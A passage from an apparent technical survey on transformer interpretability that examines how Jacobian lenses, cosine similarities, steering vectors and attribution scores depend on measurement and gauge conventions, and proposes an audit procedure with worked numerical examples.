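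Mazaheri gave the model a table that assigned letters to four languages, followed by a passage in one of them. The model had to give the letter for the passage's language or, in the control version, say whether the passage contained a question mark. He measured how much higher the language's name ranked in the Jacobian lens when the task required identifying the language. The difference peaked at layer 26 on the percentile scale and at layer 41 on the logarithmic scale. It was 3.50 in $L$ at layer 41, so the number of tokens ranked above the name was smaller by a factor of about 3,000. At layer 26 it was 1.22, a factor of about 17.

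The percentile scale compresses the later effect because the name is already near the top. Between layers 40 and 44, 92% of the readouts in the letter task had an $R$ above 0.999. A concept can also have a high percentile without being visible in the top tokens. In one control prompt, the correct language ranked 1,155th with an $R$ of 0.9953, and none of the top tokens were related to languages.

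In a second experiment, Mazaheri ran the model on a prompt with a passage in another language, copied part of its state near the end of the prompt into the original run, and read the lens three to five layers higher. The table shows how far the other language's name rose in the readout, averaged over four ways of pairing the prompts.

| Copied state | Rise in percentile rank | Rise in logarithmic rank |
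|---|---|---|
| Stream, layer 15 | 0.0071 | 0.023 |
| Stream, layer 21 | 0.0031 | 0.063 |
| Stream, layer 39 | 0.0137 | 1.908 |
| Stream, layer 48 | 0.1056 | 0.908 |
| Attention output, layer 39 | 0.0135 | 1.618 |
| Attention output, layer 48 | 0.0141 | 0.064 |

On the logarithmic scale, the effect at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at any tested layer below 36, and the lowest confidence bound was 17 times. On the percentile scale, the same ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7, and every confidence interval included 1. The attention outputs at layers 39 and 48 look equally important on the percentile scale but differ by a factor of 25 on the logarithmic scale.

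Even the direction of an effect can depend on the measure. In another version of the prompt, the model had to treat the real language as a different one named in the question. Compared with the control, this raised the real language's percentile rank by 0.0387 but lowered a third measure, its log-probability relative to words of similar frequency, by 1.26.

The best measure depends on the purpose. Finding out when a concept becomes readable requires a scale that is sensitive near the top of the list, because people read only the top few tokens. The percentile scale is better for detecting a weak shift among thousands of unlikely tokens. A claim that information enters at a particular layer is safer if it holds on both scales, and Mazaheri treats a result that holds on only one as a fact about the measure.

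*REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in Jacobian lens predictions of the words in an agent's next response. In the late layers of Qwen3.6-27B, those words had an average percentile rank of 0.635, where chance is 0.5, and 1.4% of them were among the top 50 tokens. In the early layers of GPT-OSS-20B, the average percentile was higher, at 0.710, but only 0.02% were in the top 50. An analyst who compared only the averages would conclude that the GPT-OSS-20B readout was better, even though almost none of the words were among its top 50 tokens.

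### A constant in the unembedding

The next derivation is not a published result but follows from the fact that softmax ignores a constant, as it does with attention scores. Let $w_z$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $z$, and let $x$ be the final normalised vector. Adding the same vector $u$ to every row changes the logit of each token to

$$(w_z + u)\cdot x = w_z\cdot x + u\cdot x.$$

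The second term is the same for every token, so probabilities and ranks don't change. This is a true gauge change in any model with a separate unembedding matrix. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but an analyst can subtract $u$ from its learned position embeddings to keep the input to the first layer unchanged.

Adding the same vector to every unembedding row does change the logit contributions of individual components. Suppose the normaliser is held at its recorded scale, component A writes (2, 1) to the final vector, and component B writes (1, −1). The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Paris". Adding $u = (0, 3)$ to both rows gives (1, 3) for "Rome" and (0, 4) for "Paris".

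| Quantity | Component A | Component B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" logit, original | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Rome" logit, rewritten | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| "Paris" logit, original | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Paris" logit, rewritten | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| "Rome" minus "Paris", both versions | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Component B appears to support "Rome" in the original weights and to oppose it in the rewritten ones. Its contribution to the difference between the two logits is 2 in both, because $u$ cancels. This change can therefore affect whether a head appears to raise the logit of a single answer, but not whether it appears to favour one answer over another.

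When there is no natural second answer, the analyst can centre the unembedding by subtracting the average row from each row, which also removes $u$. As with attention scores, the result depends on which average is used. A plain average gives equal weight to every token, including many that could never come next. Weighting the rows by the model's probabilities instead gives the rate at which each component's output changes the log-probability of the answer.

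Lens vectors have the same problem. For the Jacobian lens, the vector for token $z$ is $J_\ell^\top w_z$, which becomes $J_\ell^\top w_z + J_\ell^\top u$. All the vectors shift by the same amount, so their scores for a given stream shift equally and the ranking of tokens doesn't change. But each vector may point in a different direction. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes measure one concept by its score alone, without ranking the vocabulary, and that score depends on $u$. Their "J-space", the set of states that an analyst can build by adding positive multiples of a few lens vectors, also depends on $u$. Mazaheri found that a concept's coefficient in such a sum could already change by a factor of 9.1 depending on how many vectors were allowed.

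Adding the same vector $u$ to every lens vector can also change the results of interventions. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues write part of the stream as a combination of the two lens vectors and swap the coefficients. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the stream is (3, 1). The coefficients are 3 and 1, and swapping them turns the stream into (1, 3). Adding $u$ = (1, 0) to both vectors gives (2, 0) and (1, 1). The same stream now has coefficients 1 and 1, so swapping them does nothing. In general, the swap moves the stream along the difference between the two vectors. This difference does not depend on $u$, but the distance the stream moves does.

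The team's finding that swaps with the published unembedding change the model's answers still holds, because they ran those interventions on the real model, but this does limit what one can infer from a swap that fails. Training may also keep the effect small. In a model with a separate unembedding, the loss gradients of the rows sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes their average, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero, though an optimiser that adapts each step size, such as AdamW, can still change it. Subtracting the average row before computing lens vectors takes little computation and removes the doubt. The angles between lens vectors also depend on the choice of average row, whereas rotating the whole residual stream would preserve them.

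### Choices in fitting a Jacobian lens

Two analysts can fit different Jacobian lenses to the same weights, because the definition leaves several decisions open.

| Choice | Options | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Final or second to last | Second to last recovers slightly more intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attention weights | Ordinary derivative or held constant | Constant weights can give lens vectors a larger causal effect |
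| Averaging over prompts | Mean or median | Mostly similar results |
| Number of prompts | 1 to 1,000 | Ahead of the other lenses with 10, modest gains after that |
| Corpus | Leaving out early positions or structural tokens | No meaningful improvement in Sonnet 4.5 |
| Position pairs | All, or those with the most energy | Up to 18% more concept readouts in Qwen3-8B |
| Final normaliser | Average derivatives before or after it | No measurement reported |

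All but the last two rows come from Gurnee and colleagues. They ended the lens at the second-to-last layer by default because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens. The choice of target matters much more in looped models. Wang and Reid first fitted a lens to the end of Ouro's fourth pass, and it showed only punctuation during the first three passes. Lenses fitted to the end of each pass showed meaningful words from the second pass onward. With only the first lens, they might have concluded that the model did nothing interesting until its last pass.

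The Jacobian lens averages derivatives of the stream before the final normaliser and applies the normaliser only when the analyst uses the lens. Du and colleagues point out that averaging the derivatives of the logits would give a different result, because the normaliser's own derivative depends on the prompt. Suppose the relevant derivative is 1 in a prompt whose final stream has length 1, and 3 in a prompt where it has length 10. When the derivatives are averaged before the normaliser, the second prompt contributes three quarters of the total. If the normaliser simply divides by length, the derivatives after it are 1 and 0.3, and the second prompt contributes less than a quarter.

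The published formula is also ambiguous about positions. The official software sums the effects on the starting position and all later ones, then averages over starting positions. For prompts of equal length, replacing the sum with a uniform average over pairs only divides the whole matrix by a constant, which the normaliser removes, although Du and colleagues warn that this replacement would generally change the weight of the starting positions. The weights change if the analyst first averages separately over the positions that each starting position affects. In a three-token prompt, the first token affects three positions and the last affects only one. Separate averaging gives the last token's single pair a weight of 1/3 and each of the first token's pairs 1/9, whereas the official method weights them equally.

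Yan and colleagues measured the effect of averaging over only some pairs. They fitted each version on the same 200 texts and counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept appeared among the top 10 tokens.

| Pairs in the average | Concept readouts | Layers already giving the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 20% by energy | 22.14 | 1.00 |
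| Top 1% by energy | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Each position's effect on itself only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Effects on later positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Using the top 20% helped most on the multilingual prompts, but on multi-step questions the filtered lens did slightly worse than the original. A higher count may mean that the lens found the same concepts at more layers rather than more concepts. The paper describes the work as unfinished. Still, a lens that excludes all later positions keeps 91% of the concept readouts, which is surprising for a method meant to find what a model might mention later.

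According to the same paper, if the streams at a layer followed a normal distribution, the average $J_\ell$ would equal the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the average later state. For example, if $y = h^3$ and $h$ has a standard normal distribution, both the average derivative and the best slope are 3. If $h$ is instead close to 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still about 3, but the best slope is about 1. Real streams are not exactly normal, and Yan and colleagues found that the errors grow with the distance to the final layer.

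The Jacobian lens also omits the intercept of a straight-line prediction, because it multiplies the whole stream by $J_\ell$. This makes the zero vector its reference input, even though real streams may all be far from zero. If the streams at a layer share a large average, that average adds the same vector to every readout before normalisation, and a lens that used the average as its reference could rank the tokens differently.

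### A failed replication on GPT-2

An informal replication by a self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, using 60 test prompts. The Jacobian lens was worse at predicting the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of the small model, the correct token's median rank was in the thousands under the Jacobian lens and 43 or better under the logit lens. In checks of the implementation, replacing the Jacobian lens's matrix with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched direct numerical estimates.

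The choice of test probably explains much of the result. On next-token prediction, the replication agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three in Sonnet 4.5. They found that the lens had an advantage in recovering unstated intermediate concepts, which the replication did not test. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so any correction has less to improve.

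In a second test, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave the tokens one to five positions later a probability thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea behind the Jacobian lens. A lens built from effects on future outputs might be expected to do better, although a concept that a model could mention is not necessarily one of its next five tokens.

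Too little data is an unlikely cause. Increasing the number of texts from 30 to 150 made almost no difference, and 10 had been enough for Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out early positions during fitting had a much larger effect. Without the first 16 positions of each text, the average rank in the early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937, and without the first 32 it improved to 408, a factor of 20 overall. GPT-2 has a few coordinates with extremely large values, and the largest entries of the fitted matrices were in two of them, so a handful of unusual activations may dominate the average. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from leaving out early tokens in Sonnet 4.5, so the effect of this fitting choice can vary greatly between models.

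Even the best of these lenses performed much worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. Results on larger open models have been better. Mazaheri, who skipped the first 16 positions, found task-related concepts with lenses he fitted to models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. Model size may partly explain the difference, but these studies also used different tests. Running the intermediate-concept prompts on small and large models with the same fitting settings would separate the two explanations, if the small models can answer the prompts.

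## Cosine similarity, directions and steering vectors

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether two hidden states in a model have similar content, or whether two directions encode the same concept. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Whether the result depends on the gauge varies with where in the model the vectors come from.

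### Cosines under an invertible change

Cain considers a hidden vector $h$ that goes straight into a linear map $W$. For any invertible matrix $D$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$.

For example, three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ have two-dimensional hidden vectors, and the output weights are (2, 1). The analyst multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and divides its output weight by 4.

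| Quantity | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors of $a$, $b$, $c$ | (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, 3) | (4, 1), (4, 0), (4, 3) |
| Outputs | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 5 |
| Cosine of $a$ and $b$ | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Cosine of $a$ and $c$ | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Nearest neighbour of $a$ | $c$ | $b$ |

In general, the dot product of two vectors $u$ and $v$ becomes

$$(Du)^\top(Dv) = u^\top (D^\top D)\,v,$$

and the new cosine is this number divided by the lengths of $Du$ and $Dv$. All cosines stay the same only if $D^\top D$ is a multiple of the identity, which means that $D$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling. If $D$ can be any invertible matrix, the analyst can give two non-parallel vectors any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

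Cain tested this on a small network for handwritten digits and a convolutional network for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. In both, the rewritten model made the same prediction on every test image. The average cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on the digits and 0.05 on the photographs. An image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the rewrite had an average Jaccard index of 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that index have about 8.4 members in common, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, rather than the 28% Cain infers.

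The effect grows with the condition number of $D$, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, $D$ is a rotation and the cosines stayed the same. At 20, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the photographs.

Cain inserts $D$ as an extra step before the classifier. If the hidden layer ends in a relu, no change to the earlier weights can produce a general $D$, so the new network doesn't fit the original architecture. Single neurons can still be rescaled within that architecture, as in the example, so cosines between relu activations are gauge-dependent even in the strict sense.

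### What the normaliser allows

Cain notes that residual pathways and normalisation may limit the choice of coordinates in transformers, and in fact they limit it severely. Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the residual stream of an RMSNorm model without changing its output.

RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. The analyst first has to move the gains into the weight matrices that follow, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Now let $U$ be a rotation, so that $U^\top U = I$. The analyst multiplies the embeddings and everything that a layer adds to the stream by $U$, and replaces every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WU^\top$. Since a rotation preserves length,

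$$\mathrm{norm}(Ux) = U\,\mathrm{norm}(x), \qquad WU^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(Ux) = W\,\mathrm{norm}(x).$$

Each layer thus works with the same numbers as before and adds $U$ times its old output to $Ux$. The cosines don't change, because $(Ux)^\top(Uy) = x^\top y$. The skip connection carries the same $U$ through every layer, so cosines between vectors from different layers don't change either. The rescaling by depth discussed earlier for lenses also preserves cosines, since it multiplies each vector by a positive number.

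Other invertible matrices fail at the normaliser, which divides each stream by its length. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) makes this point in a proof about which weights an attacker can recover. For example, the streams (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but doubling the first coordinate changes their lengths to 7.21 and 8.54. After the normaliser divides by these lengths and the next matrix undoes the doubling, the layer receives the first vector at 69% of its correct length and the second at 59%. Because the error varies with the input, no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

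This protection covers the stream but not the vector a layer receives after the gain is applied. An analyst can move any part of the gain into the next matrix, which rescales the coordinates of the normalised vector by different factors. Cosines between the inputs to an attention layer can therefore change even when cosines between the streams do not.

LayerNorm adds a further freedom. Every layer of a model such as GPT-2 subtracts the stream's mean before using it, so adding the same number to all coordinates doesn't change the output. It can change the cosine similarity, however. The streams (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) have a cosine of −0.5, and adding 3 to every coordinate, for instance through the position embeddings, raises it to 0.90. Subtracting the mean before comparing streams removes this effect. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites the model to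 move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which leaves an RMSNorm that allows rotations.

### Keys, queries and values

A standard attention head doesn't normalise queries or keys before taking their dot product, so any invertible linear change to the keys can be offset by a compensating change to the queries. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and the query (2, 5) gives them scores of 2 and 5. Changing the keys to (1, 0) and (3, 1) and the query to (2, −1) leaves both scores the same but raises the cosine between the keys to 0.95.

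Cosines between keys still depend on convention under RoPE, because the analyst can rescale each rotating pair of coordinates. The keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first pair in the keys and dividing it by three in the queries raises their cosine to 0.8 without changing the attention scores.

François and Ravera restrict the query-key freedom to rotations applied identically to queries and keys, which would make cosines between keys invariant. But the change in the two-key example is not a rotation and still preserves the scores, so the restriction is the paper's choice, not a limit set by the function. For values, they allow any invertible change, as the function does.

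To compare tokens inside a head, an analyst can use vectors that do not depend on the head's coordinates, such as the projected values $W_O v_j$. For keys in a model without RoPE, the corresponding vector is $W_Q^\top k_j$, the direction at the query position that raises the score of token $j$. Subtracting the average over tokens from these vectors also removes any constant added by the value or key biases.

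Some published cosine measurements depend on the choice of convention, and others do not. Cain's networks end in a linear classifier and allow every invertible change of basis, including those that alter cosines. Cain reports that Steck and colleagues showed in 2024 that cosines between the learned vectors of matrix factorisation models can be arbitrary, because the model's predictions depend only on products of two factors. Cosines between an attention head's queries and keys can be arbitrary for the same reason. Ethayarajh's 2019 study measured word vectors in GPT-2's residual stream, where rotations preserve cosines but a shift of the mean does not. In Llama and Qwen models, which use RMSNorm, cosines between steering vectors are unchanged by any rotation of the residual stream.

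### Different steering vectors with similar effects

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream as the model runs, to change its behaviour. Analysts usually obtain the vector by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, such as formality. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that successfully steering a model with such a vector does not show that the vector represents the trait.

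Only one of their paper's two arguments is about the gauge. In an appendix, they rewrite the hidden vector as $Ah$ and adjust the next weights to compensate. The steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, which describes the same intervention in the new coordinates, so adding it has the same effect as before.

In a single model with fixed weights, steering along $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the stream. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some direction $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same first-order effect on the logits, although they are different vectors in the same coordinates. Rotating the stream preserves the cosine between them but does not determine which one represents the trait.

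The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they built a vector from 50 prompt pairs, then added random directions perpendicular to it. They used separate classifiers to score the trait in the generated text. They measured differences with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also compared each vector with a second one, the direction in which the activations on the same prompts varied most.

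| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Average $d$, ten perpendicular directions | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Average $d$ per trait, 50 directions | 0.08 to 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Cosine between the two extracted vectors | −0.54 to 0.32 | −0.32 to 0.27 |
| Largest $d$ between the two extracted vectors | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Logit change from a perpendicular vector of equal length, relative to steering | 54% to 84% | 85% to 105% |

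The first four rows support the claim for trait scores, at least on these prompts. In a further test with other topics and genres, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original type of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

The last row is evidence against the null-space explanation, because adding a perpendicular vector in Qwen moved the logits about as far as steering itself did. The paper emphasises that this movement was smaller than the distance between the logits under $v$ and under an unrelated random vector, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But the distance between $v$ and its perturbed version is $\|v\|$, while the distance between $v$ and a random vector of equal length is about $\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|$. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would therefore be about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, which is close to Qwen's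 ratios of 0.67 to 0.73.

The estimate of the null space's size is also indirect. Over 200 prompts, activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But adding a direction along which activations vary little can still have a large effect, and the paper acknowledges that it did not check the estimate against the Jacobian.

The pair of Llama sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had a $d$ of only 0.19. Two partly opposed vectors could have the same effect because of their other components, but it is also possible that neither moved the sentiment score much. Comparing both with the unsteered model would distinguish these explanations. The experiments establish only that a trait score is too coarse to single out one vector, even where the logits differ clearly.

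### Axes that training prefers

An analyst may object that they are studying one trained network, not all its equivalent copies, and that training may favour certain coordinate axes. If it does, an analysis that treats every rotation as equally good discards information about that network.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found such a preference. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought it almost exactly to 3.

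To find the cause, the team replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred coordinates, but the outliers remained. Rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss, so the forward pass did not depend on the original axes. The team also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates the layers compute in instead of in the stream. These results left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause.

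Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. On its first step, the gradient (3, 4) becomes roughly (1, 1). If the analyst first rotates the coordinates so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step is (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Ordinary gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in both cases.

Later experiments support this explanation. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model and found that the preference disappeared when they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running averages in a rotated basis, which effectively eliminated the outliers.

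The objection is correct that coordinates matter to training, because the starting gauge can affect which function a model learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, but one copy's queries and keys were rotated. With gradient descent, the copies continued to compute the same function, apart from rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56% of their size.

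This does not imply that any particular coordinate carries meaning, or that cosines inside a head do. Anyone who relies on a preferred basis has to measure that preference. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) provide a suitable test in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They took the residual streams of 12 language models and matched every unit of a target to the single coordinate that correlated with it best. They then checked the match on new sentences and repeated the procedure after random rotations. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference.

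| Target | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses to sentences, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses to sentences, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

For linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, the average correlation was 0.018 to 0.054 higher with the original axes. All 12 models showed an advantage for the original axes on the brain data, and at least 9 did for each type of feature. But a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes for every model and target, usually by a wide margin. In the Pythia models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and averaged 0.014 at the end.

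These results justify examining individual coordinates of a trained model, with a random rotation as the control. They give little reason to expect a concept to occupy a single coordinate. They cover only the residual stream, so anyone defending the use of cosines between raw keys would need a similar comparison with randomly rewritten keys.

Outlier coordinates cause a different problem for cosines in the residual stream. The vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine of 0.995, although their second coordinates have opposite signs. Every rotation preserves this value, so a cosine can be invariant under rotation and still reflect little more than one large shared component.

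### A metric taken from the outputs

One response is to define length and angle using the model's outputs instead of the ordinary dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed this in 2023 and called it the causal inner product. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to be perpendicular.

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary. The causal inner product of two directions in the space of unembedding rows is $w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w'$, and the matching product for two final normalised vectors is $x^\top \Sigma y$. If an invertible $D$ changes these vectors to $Dx$ and $Dy$, the unembedding rows change by $D^{-\top}$, and

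$$(Dx)^\top\,(D^{-\top}\Sigma D^{-1})\,(Dy) = x^\top \Sigma y.$$

The resulting cosine is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the logits that the two vectors produce. Suppose the hidden layer in the opening example feeds three tokens with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The logits are (1, 1, −2) for $a$, (1, 0, −1) for $b$ and (1, 3, −4) for $c$. The correlation with $a$ is 0.87 for $b$ and 0.96 for $c$, whichever coordinates the analyst uses. Adding the same vector to every unembedding row doesn't change these correlations either, because a covariance subtracts the average.

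At an earlier layer, the analyst could apply the same idea through the Jacobian $J$ and use $x^\top J^\top \Sigma J y$. Two steering vectors that differ only by a direction $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$ would then have a cosine of 1. However, $J$ depends on the prompt, so the angle between two directions would also depend on the prompt unless the analyst averages over prompts. Weighting the tokens differently would also change the angles, as with centring the unembedding.

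Whitening, Cain's preferred standard form, takes its metric from the activations instead. It also gives the same cosines in every gauge, but it enlarges directions along which the activations hardly vary. In the digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one. If the low-variance directions hold mostly noise, the cosine will mostly reflect that noise, even though it is gauge-invariant.

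### Subspaces that recur across training runs

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for what separately trained models have in common. The method collects the centred activations at a layer in a matrix $H$ and the derivatives of a chosen output with respect to them in a matrix $J$. It then decomposes the product $HJ^\top$ to find a core, which is a small subspace in which the activations both vary and affect the output. A core is sufficient if the model still does the task when only that part of the activation remains, and necessary if removing it destroys performance.

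An invertible change turns $H$ into $HD^\top$ and $J$ into $JD^{-1}$, so the product $HJ^\top$ stays the same, and the method finds the same core in new coordinates. The result of the removal test can change, because the test splits the activation into perpendicular parts and an invertible change may not keep them perpendicular. If the core is the first axis and the activation is (1, 1), keeping the core leaves (1, 0). Under a change that adds the second coordinate to the first, the activation becomes (2, 1), and keeping the core leaves (2, 0), which is also (2, 0) in the old coordinates, twice the original result. Rotations keep the parts perpendicular, so the test is sound in the stream of an RMSNorm model.

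Schiffman first trained three small transformers on sequences drawn from four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each model had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional hidden state. The cores of different models overlapped by only 0.02 to 0.04, but this is expected even if the mechanisms are the same, because each model's stream can have its own rotation and two random subspaces of this size overlap by about 3/64, or 0.05. Canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by invertible linear changes on either side, gave correlations near 0.99. However, an accurate model of this task has to distinguish only four cases, so the shared function alone could explain the close agreement in three dimensions.

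Six pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, provide stronger evidence. A single direction in a late layer was enough for the choice between singular and plural verbs. Schiffman scored the models by the probability that a plural prompt favours plural verbs more than a singular prompt does, where 0.5 is chance. Keeping only that direction gave scores of at least 0.91, removing it gave at most 0.25, and reversing it gave at most 0.10. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated between model families at 0.62 to 0.94.

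Two steering vectors can also have the same effect when added to the stream but different effects when their directions are removed from it. Suppose only the first coordinate of the stream affects a trait. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) then has the same effect on the trait. But if the stream is (3, 0), removing its component along (1, 0) reduces the first coordinate to 0, while removing its component along (1, 5) reduces it only to 2.88. The vector (1, 5) therefore steers as well as (1, 0) but poorly describes where the model represents the trait.

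Even a core that passes these tests has properties the task does not fix. In transformers trained to add numbers modulo 53, different runs used different sets of rotations to do the same sum. When training with weight decay continued long after the models had learned the task, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. Without weight decay, they stayed compact. The number of dimensions needed to perform the task remained stable, but the number Schiffman had to remove to destroy performance rose.

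## Testing whether a reported mechanism survives a change of convention

An analyst can test whether a result depends on the gauge by rewriting the model in another gauge and measuring again. Kim designed such a test for gradient scores. The procedure below extends it to other readouts and to conventions that don't change the weights.

1. Write down the claim and the decision that rests on it.
2. List the conventions behind the measurement: the gauge, the backward rule, the reference input, the scale and, for an intervention, the replacement value.
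3. Apply exact function-preserving changes in high precision and confirm that the logits do not move.
4. Measure a quantity that theory says must move by a known factor under the same change.
5. Recompute the readout and compare its values, the ranking, the top-k set and the decision.
6. Vary the choices that are not gauge changes and report what holds under all of them.
7. If the claim fails, use an invariant quantity, justify one convention or narrow the claim.

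Kim's audits report four numbers: the largest change in any logit, the rank correlation between the old and new scores, the share of the top k components that stay in the top k, and the size of the change in the decision. If any logit changes by more than rounding error, the audit is invalid, because a difference in the scores could then come from a changed function. If the scores fail the audit, Kim applies a proposed remedy and repeats the comparison under the same rewriting.

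The change of convention must be one that the architecture allows. A model with RoPE, for example, allows fewer changes to queries and keys. Passing a numerical test shows only that the mechanism survives the changes the analyst tried. If an algebraic proof covers every allowed change, the numerical test mainly serves to catch programming errors.

### One claim, worked through

Suppose a researcher reports that head A matters more than head B for a model's answer "Rome". Their team has time to study only one head and will choose A because of this report.

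The model in this invented example has biases in its attention layers and a gated MLP. Leaving out the final normaliser, the logit of "Rome" exceeds that of "Paris" by

$$D = a + b\,u,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of the two heads along the relevant directions. The MLP multiplies $b$ by $u$, a value that neither head affects. On this prompt $a = 5$, $b = 3$ and $u = 2$, so $D = 11$.

The researcher used the halving rule, which gives A a credit of 5 and B a credit of 3, half of the product. For the other conventions, the researcher used the published weights as the gauge, zero as the reference and the logit difference as the scale. There was no intervention, so there was no replacement value.

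The analyst now makes two separate rewrites. The first multiplies head A's value weights and bias by 4 and divides its output weights by 4. The second moves a constant of 4 from A's values into the layer's output bias, which is possible because the attention weights sum to one. After this shift, $a$ is 1, the bias supplies 4, and $D$ is still 4 + 1 + 6 = 11.

The largest change in any logit is $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $6 \times 10^{-14}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding error shrinks like this as precision increases, whereas an error in the rewriting itself would remain.

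Unchanged logits could also mean that the software never loaded the new weights, so the analyst checks that A's value vectors are 4.0000 times as long after the rescaling and that A's average output falls by 4.0000 after the shift. Mazaheri used the same kind of control, checking that the Jacobian matrix doubled at one layer and stayed the same at the next.

| Check | Published weights | After rescaling | After the shift |
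|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of A | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Credit of B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ranking | A, B | A, B | B, A |
| Top head | A | A | B |
| Head to study | A | A | B |

The claim survives the rescaling and fails after the shift. With more than two heads, the analyst would also report the rank correlation.

The team still needs to know which head to study, so the analyst varies the remaining choices. Over a set of reference prompts, A's output averages 4 and B's averages 1. The analyst also takes replacement outputs from three other prompts, called donors, where $(a, b)$ is (2, 3), (4, 0) and (6, 0).

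| Measure | A | B | Higher | Same after the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving rule, reference zero | 5 | 3 | A | No |
| Ordinary gradient, reference zero | 5 | 6 | B | No |
| Halving rule, reference average | 1 | 2 | B | Yes |
| Fall in $D$, output replaced by zero | 5 | 6 | B | No |
| Fall in $D$, output replaced by average | 1 | 4 | B | Yes |
| Fall in $D$, first donor | 3 | 0 | A | Yes |
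| Fall in $D$, second donor | 1 | 6 | B | Yes |
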